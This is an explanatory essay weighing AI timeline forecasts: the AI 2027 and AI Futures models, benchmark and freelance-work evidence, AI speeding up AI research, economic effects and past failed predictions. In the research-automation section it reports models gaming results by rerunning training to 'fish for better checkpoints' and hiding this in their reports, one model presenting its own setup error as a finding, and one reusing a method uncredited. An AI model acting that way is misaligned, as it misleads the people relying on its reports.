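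Lifland guessed that this would require a time horizon of ten years, and another forecaster guessed six weeks. Ten years is about 80 times as long as six weeks, or 6.3 doublings. If the time horizon doubles steadily every 4.5 months, it would take more than two years to grow from the lower requirement to the higher one.

The computational physicist and blogger titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main target was the curve. The forecasters gave about 40% of the probability to ordinary exponential growth and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is finite:

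4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years to become a superhuman coder, the curve would still reach that point before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain.

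A curve with this property could still be a good approximation for a few years, so titotal looked for reasons to choose it, but found them weak. One was that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training them. If this affects the measured trend at all, it makes recent progress look faster than it was. Another was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because an amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience.

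The model also fitted the past badly. It included an equation for how much AI was speeding up research. When titotal applied this equation to past years, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. A graph that the project had shared as its prediction did not come from the model.

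METR had only 11 data points at the time, and many different curves can fit so few points closely. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with some argument behind it, gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

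Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, removed the argument about release dates and agreed that the graph was misleading. They did not accept that the errors invalidated their conclusion. They argued that a forecaster has to include important effects even without data to measure them, because leaving an effect out amounts to assuming it is zero. They also defended the curve's underlying idea that doublings should get easier eventually, even if not yet, because someone able to manage a 100-year project could probably manage a 1,000-year one. They thought that without this speed-up, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely but still have more than a 10% chance.

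Both sides have a point, because they were judging different claims. The critique does not rule out a superhuman coder by 2027, and most of titotal's own six curves reached one within ten years. But it undermines the impression that data and simulations produced the date. The date came mostly from the forecasters' judgments, which the simulation turned into a distribution.

### The AI Futures Model

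Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new one, which follows a single leading AI company through three stages.

The first stage ends with the automated coder. The model tracks effective computation, E, which is the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, S:

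E = C × S

The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model uses METR's trend to convert that horizon into a level of E, then calculates when E will reach it. Growth in C is projected from chip purchases and slows over time. Growth in S comes from research, which AI contributes to before it can do all of the coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as E rises. Extra programmers get in each other's way, so in the model a hundredfold increase in coding labour makes coding only about ten times faster. Research speeds up by even less, because experiments also use chips.

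The second stage is about "research taste", the judgment needed to choose a direction, pick experiments and learn from the results. The model assumes that a top researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical one, and that AI's taste improves as E grows. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs any human researchers.

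The third stage is the feedback loop. The model's central equation gives the yearly growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

Here R is research effort, which is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.3, then each time S doubles, the company needs 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Growth slows if the better AI raises research effort by only 19%, but if it raises it by 32%, the next doubling comes sooner and research effort rises again.

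No one has measured either side of this race at the relevant level of ability. With Lifland's inputs, the loop fades in the middle case, where each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. New chips also keep arriving, so superintelligence is still possible in the model when the loop fades. The model gave a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years.

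These percentages are shares of simulations. The forecaster gives a range for each uncertain input. The computer then draws a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times. If 26% of the runs finish within a year, the model's probability is 26%. The result is only as reliable as the ranges, and the project acknowledges that many of them are intuitive guesses.

The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo intuitively favoured an earlier date but kept the model's median and widened its range in both directions.

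### Why the dates moved

The December model gave a much later date than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's middle estimates for every input, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 if the old model used its superexponential curve. If it used the exponential one, the starting date was September 2028 and the shift was just over three years. The project broke down the larger shift by cause:

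| Change | Approximate effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

Most of the five-year change came from rethinking the model. The clearest contribution from new data was about 0.6 years, because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. The largest contribution came partly from correcting a mistake in reasoning. The old model ignored that improvements get harder to find, so it implied that if AI doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. A bug in the code had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all of the coding.

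The next revision, in spring 2026, instead moved both forecasters' medians for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New measurements of time horizons played a larger part this time. But some of Kokotajlo's shift came from lowering his estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one, which removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, this change accounts for about six months, or a third of his total shift.

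In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project tried to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to set the requirement. The first uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The forecasters guess how much a leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, and they assume that revenue growth will soon slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

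The second method, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of one means no help, so they treat the gain as the speed-up minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

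All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of chips and staff, and the same people chose the inputs for each. The project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple speed-up calculation before he settled on his inputs. The evidence for the speed-up is also poor. In one comparison used to estimate the speed-up's growth, the project set the median answer from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool against a different kind of average from a later survey.

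### Changing one input

The speed-up calculation is simple, so it is easy to see how each guess affects the result. The table starts with Kokotajlo's three estimates in August 2026 and changes one at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Spring 2028 |
| Speed-up today, instead of twofold | 1.2-fold | Spring 2029 |
| Speed-up today, instead of twofold | 1.04-fold | Spring 2030 |
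| Speed-up needed, instead of 20-fold | 32-fold | Autumn 2028 |
| Time for the gain to double, instead of 5 months | 3.5 months | Late 2027 |
| Time for the gain to double, instead of 5 months | 10 months | Early 2030 |

All the new values except the ten months have a basis. METR found speed-ups of 1.04- to 1.2-fold in a study that it thought understated the true effect, the full model implies 32-fold, and the project got 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys after a correction. The method looks robust to these changes, since every row gives a date by 2030, but every row also assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a constant pace until AI can do the whole job. If the last tenth of programming is much harder to automate than the rest, the real date could be later than any in the table.

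The full model is far more sensitive when it relies on time horizons. If doublings of the time horizon stop getting easier and everything else stays the same, the date Kokotajlo gave in December 2025 moves five years later, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date becomes 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that varying how quickly the doublings get easier over a wider range could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a difference that covers most of the distance between the near-term view and the middle view.

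Kwa thought time horizons too poorly defined to settle that number, so he built a model without them. It has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He calls the share of AI research tasks that AI can do f, and assumes that people do only the remaining tasks. Research output is then:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power, while α and ζ set how much each contributes. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the last 1%, so each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. But Kwa estimates that α is only about 0.2, so this extra labour raises research output only about 2.5-fold (100^0.2). Growth in computing power contributes more than automation does by itself.

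The median date for 99% automation was late 2032. It depended mostly on how fast improvements get harder to find and how much AI has to improve to automate more of the work. For the second of these, Kwa's range is wide enough that getting from 50% to 99% automation takes about a 1,000-fold increase in effective computation at the fast end and more than a 200-million-fold increase at the slow end. Kwa starts with effective computation growing about 13-fold a year. If that rate held, the smaller increase would take 2.7 years and the larger 7.5, so this one guess could change the forecast by nearly five years.

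Kwa made some cautious assumptions in his model. AI never automates the last fraction of the work, and its abilities can't become infinite. He still concluded that any reasonable model will give a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. To get a later date from Kwa's model, someone would have to set both of the influential inputs near their slow ends, not just make them slightly more pessimistic. But LeCun expects something very like a wall, and the model has no input for the probability that he is right.

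### Honest updating or a loose model

One way to judge a changing forecast is to compare each revision with the uncertainty the forecaster had already stated. Lifland's median moved by less than two years in early 2026, which is small given that his 80% range had covered almost 60 years.

The remodelling of 2025 is harder to excuse. A model's date should move when AI improves faster than expected, but this one moved by three to five years because the forecasters found a bug, a missing input and a false assumption. The earlier distribution had left out the most important source of error, which was the model itself. The forecasters had partly guarded against this. When *AI 2027* appeared, one version of the model had given Lifland December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He made that adjustment from his experience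 of forecasting, not from the model.

New omissions have kept turning up since. Until mid-2026, the model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after researchers improve the software, so it overstated the chance of very fast progress after the automated coder arrives. Anyone using the model should expect more omissions and widen the range to allow for them.

A forecaster's revisions should also be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next month has reason to choose it now. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and that he expected his next revision to go in that direction, which it did. He may have wanted to understand the information better first, but in the meantime his published median was later than the one he expected to hold.

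Other forecasters' numbers are no firmer. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raised their estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and described these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift with further thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked on the same model with the same data for more than a year, but their medians were still two years apart in the spring of 2026.

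The models can't support a precise probability, because a few defensible changes to their inputs can easily move the estimated chance of an automated coder by 2030 from 50% to 70%. They do support the weaker conclusion that a date within ten years follows from plausible assumptions, several of which simply extend measured trends. A sceptic who gives such dates a 1% chance has to be nearly certain that at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

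A loosely constrained model can err in either direction, so its looseness is not a reason to expect later dates. The model behind *AI 2027* gave dates that its makers later judged too early, while Cotra's model underestimated growth and gave dates that were too late. Both gave ranges that were too narrow, and correcting this adds probability to both earlier and later dates.

Better data could reduce the uncertainty in these forecasts more than better equations could. Kwa is mainly uncertain about how fast algorithms are improving and how much real work each gain in ability allows AI to take over. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from a careful study of how much AI speeds up programmers than from time horizons. He would want the study repeated every six months for several years, but no such series existed when he built the model.

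## Whether test results predict real work, faster research and economic change

Forecasting models extend measured trends, such as METR's time horizons, to a level the forecaster has chosen. That level matters only if AI with high test scores can also do people's jobs, speed up AI research, and eventually change the economy. Supporters of the near-term view infer at least the first two from high scores, while supporters of the gradual view doubt some or all of these inferences. New evidence on each appeared in the second half of 2026.

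### From tests to jobs

Most AI benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade easily, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them, as Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Researchers have also built two tests from paid work, and people judge the results.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the larger one in *Remote Labor Index*. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. They got most of the projects by hiring professionals on the freelancing site Upwork and buying samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional at least 11.5 hours, and some took more than 100.

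The AI gets the brief and the files. A trained evaluator compares its work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the job they paid for. The AI's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues decided against grading with detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

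In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Anthropic's new model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in those 13 months, from 1:39 to roughly 7:10. Another rise of that size would take the score to 95% by the end of 2027, but the projects AI still fails are probably harder than the ones it can already do.

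An AI that completes 41.3% of projects may be doing a much smaller share of the work. Projects took 28.9 hours on average, but the median was 11.5, so the longer half accounts for at least 80% of the hours. If AI succeeded only on the shortest 41.3%, those projects would make up at most 16% of the total hours (0.413 × 11.5 ÷ 28.9). Mazeika and colleagues also left out several kinds of work that many jobs largely consist of: physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

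In the second test, the research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the AI.

In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy, but still produced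 a chart that was too cluttered to make its point clear.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

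An AI can match freelancers on 40% of their projects and still fail all of Epoch's tasks, because for Epoch's tasks it has to gather the context itself and meet every requirement. The brief for a freelance project contains everything the AI needs, and its work only has to be as good as one professional's.

That higher standard matters to an employer. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. If AI produces a flawed draft, the employee might spend two hours finding the mistakes and three fixing them. This halves the time, but the employer still needs somebody who could have written the report. If the AI's drafts can be used without checking, the employer doesn't need anyone. AI's effect on jobs could therefore stay modest while its scores climb from 65% to 95%, and then grow quickly as it becomes able to do whole tasks reliably. Epoch has already seen this happen with one task,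 making basic charts. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

The two tests also give some idea of how well ordinary benchmarks predict real work. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of benchmark results, and they also scored about the same on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own tasks. Higher benchmark scores are good evidence that a new generation of models can do more real work, but they don't show how much more, and they don't reliably show which of two models released at about the same time will do better.

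This evidence favors the near-term view on speed. Scores on freelance work rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which should not have happened if benchmarks measured little more than the ability to pass benchmarks. The gradual view is still right about the present, since AI can't yet be left to do most professional work without supervision. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and notes that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

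It would count against the near-term view if the best score on the freelance projects were still below 60% at the end of 2027 while benchmark scores kept rising, because this would suggest that benchmarks are a poor guide to the rest of the work. The gradual view would be hard to defend if organisations like Epoch had by then handed most of their tasks to AI and stopped checking the results.

### From coding to research

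Near-term forecasts depend most on research at AI companies. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, but coding is only part of the research.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 40 days writing code, 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips.

| What AI changes | Coding | Judgement | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
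|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 days | 20 days | 40 days | 100 days | None |
| Coding becomes ten times faster | 4 days | 20 days | 40 days | 64 days | 1.6-fold |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 days | 20 days | 40 days | 60 days | 1.7-fold |
| Coding becomes ten times faster, and better choices halve the experiments needed | 4 days | 20 days | 20 days | 44 days | 2.3-fold |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further achieves almost nothing. Avoiding useless experiments helps much more, but that takes good judgement. Real researchers lose less time to waiting than the table shows, because they can do other work while an experiment runs.

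Real research also has many more parts than the example. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing problems as they appear, and rates how far AI has automated each one. It points out that METR's time horizons miss many of the work's complexities. An AI that can adjust a small model may be unable to coordinate five projects at once across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success.

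METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring the company's progress as a whole. METR estimated that this progress was about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models.

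The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate.

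METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be adding about 70% to the old pace (0.8 × 0.9). On the lower figure of 1.4, it would be adding about 30%. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The judgement of Anthropic's models may therefore be improving much more slowly than their test scores.

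If the twofold figure is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour:

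research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To get two to three times the output from the same chips, a company then needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's figure.

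The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because it relies on the assumption that output grows with the square root of labour. If labour matters less than that, the required speed-up is much larger. In Kwa's model of AI research, output grows with labour to the power of only 0.2, so doubling output would take 32 times the labour (2⁵). People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

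Randomised experiments are a better guide. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had one of the two models, the pilot doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI. It also tested only one task, and that task had an easily measured goal, the kind that suits AI best.

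AI does much worse when it has to do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. The models had never seen it. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and over the same training time it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

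Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would produce some good scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. A company that used these models as researchers would need people to check everything they did, which would cancel some of the time saved.

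Newer models whose training data probably described the human method still couldn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method without crediting it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

Epoch's comparison is harsh on the models in one respect, because researchers publish the methods that work and abandon most of the others. A typical human attempt with the same resources might have fallen well short too. Epoch also compared the models with only one human method.

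Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a similar result using a different method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both finished results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such failures are easy to miss because most tests of AI research use narrow tasks on which a computer can verify success.

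All of this is consistent with METR's finding. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the ideas and AI does much of the work of testing them, whereas Epoch and Kirgis tested AI by itself. A company can double its pace even if AI can't replace any of its researchers.

It is harder to tell whether progress can keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that if the gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in the example above, AI that only writes code cannot speed up research more than 1.7-fold, however good it gets. To speed up research far more than twofold, AI has to take over more of the judgement, and so far it is bad at this when it works alone.

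The evidence favours the near-term view on whether AI can speed up AI research, and the speed-up came sooner than some of that view's supporters expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the overall pace of progress. The company told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A doubling doesn't rule out the gradual view's claim about bottlenecks, because a bottleneck could still limit the speed-up to threefold.

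The answer should be clearer by late 2027. If Anthropic is using far more AI by then but its progress has fallen back towards the old rate, the feedback loop is weaker than the near-term view requires. Progress that stayed at twice the old rate would be harder to interpret. Improvements get harder to find, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain that pace. The strongest evidence against the gradual view would be an AI that, working alone, regularly matched new human methods it had never seen.

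### From ability to economic change

AI could become very capable without changing the economy much for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Many people have tried it at work, but far fewer depend on it. Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

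Profits have changed little. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. Supporters of the gradual view can fairly cite this, but profits are a poor measure of AI's value. If every law firm in a city uses AI to halve the cost of drafting contracts, competition will push them to cut prices. Their clients will benefit, but the firms' profits may be no higher than before.

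Studies disagree about whether AI is reducing young people's employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

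A fall in hiring without a fall in total employment is consistent with an early effect of AI, because it is easier for a company to stop recruiting than to dismiss people. But AI may not have caused all of it. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In France, the comparison starts in late 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT and AI could do much less of anyone's job than it can now. At most, these studies support a modest effect on people starting their careers, and none found the mass unemployment that people often associate with advanced AI.

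The strongest economic evidence for the near-term view is the growth in what customers pay for AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Customers wouldn't keep increasing their spending this quickly if AI were useful only for passing tests. Todd argues that competition from free models probably keeps the price of AI below its value, in which case revenue understates how useful it is.

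The rising growth rate is less impressive than it seems, because it comes largely from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, from $11 billion to $45 billion, and 4.9-fold in the second, to $222.5 billion, even though each company's growth rate stays the same. The combined growth rate can keep rising only until the faster-growing company dominates the total, and only if that company can keep growing tenfold a year.

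Revenue is also rising much faster than the number of businesses using AI, so existing customers must be spending far more. Much of this growth could come from a few industries, such as software, while most of the economy hardly changes. At about $100 billion a year, the leading companies' combined revenue is only about a thousandth of the world economy.

The evidence on economic change so far therefore favors the gradual view. This is evidence against forecasts that the world will be transformed very soon after AI becomes capable enough, but it doesn't make an early date for AGI less likely.

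How strongly this evidence counts depends on why AI's economic effects have been small. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI isn't good enough yet, because work that meets 65% of an employer's requirements still needs a person to check and repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how slowly organisations, laws and habits change. Both explanations fit the data from 2026. If Hong and colleagues are right, employers should hand over each kind of work soon after AI can do all of it to their standard, and employment in those occupations should fall within a few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most employers should take much longer to hand over work, even after AI has passed every test they can think of.

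Epoch's experience with charts supports the first explanation, since it began automating the task as soon as a model could do it. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, and it had no laws or unions to deal with. It would be much better evidence if a hospital or a bank automated a task that quickly.

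## How much past failures and priors should count

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Many people give the near-term view a very low prior, so test scores and revenue figures would have to be very strong evidence to persuade them.

Williams uses the term "default scepticism" for doubt about predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon. People who make these predictions expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. "Crazy things rarely happen," Williams writes, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. People have often predicted that the world was about to change completely, and they have nearly always been wrong.

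The argument is strongest against the claim that AI will transform the world within a few years, because nothing like that has happened before. It is much weaker against the claim that an automated coder will arrive soon, since machines have already taken over whole occupations, such as the telephone operator's.

### What the field's founders predicted

Critics of near-term forecasts often cite failed predictions by the founders of AI research. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) dates it to 1960. In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that within a generation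 "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start designing better machines in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994.

All of these forecasts failed, but Muehlhauser, who read them in context, thinks people exaggerate how wild some of them were. Simon expected people to keep many jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Although he was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do, he was predicting less than HLMI, which requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than people.

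A famous quotation from Minsky may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Other researchers were more cautious than Simon and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. About three in five therefore chose a period that has ended without human-level AI, but the rest could still be right.

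Muehlhauser found that optimism about reaching human-level AI soon peaked between 1956 and 1973, so it is misleading to say that AI researchers have promised it in every decade. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in one narrow field. Most of the famous failed predictions came from a few people who worked in the same small field and shared many assumptions, so they are closer to one mistake than to dozens of separate ones.

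Forecasters could repeat a mistake made by many of AI's founders, who thought that chess drew on the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered it would be close to mastering everything else. In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, *Fortune* described a "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and assume that they are on the way to a useful thinking machine. Today's forecasters who expect advanced AI soon treat programming much as the founders treated chess. They have a better reason, because an AI that writes software can help people build better AI, which a chess program can't do. But they still have to show that an AI that excels at programming will soon be good at the rest of AI research.

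### Always twenty years away

A common joke is that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested that claim against 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or an estimate specific enough for Armstrong to convert to a single year.

Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the 95 predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

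The finding about experts was an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that they seem to have misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they took it to show whether the person making it was an expert. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

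| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The joke fits people working on AGI much better than other AI researchers. This may be because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely choose to work on it. The sample is also narrow. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

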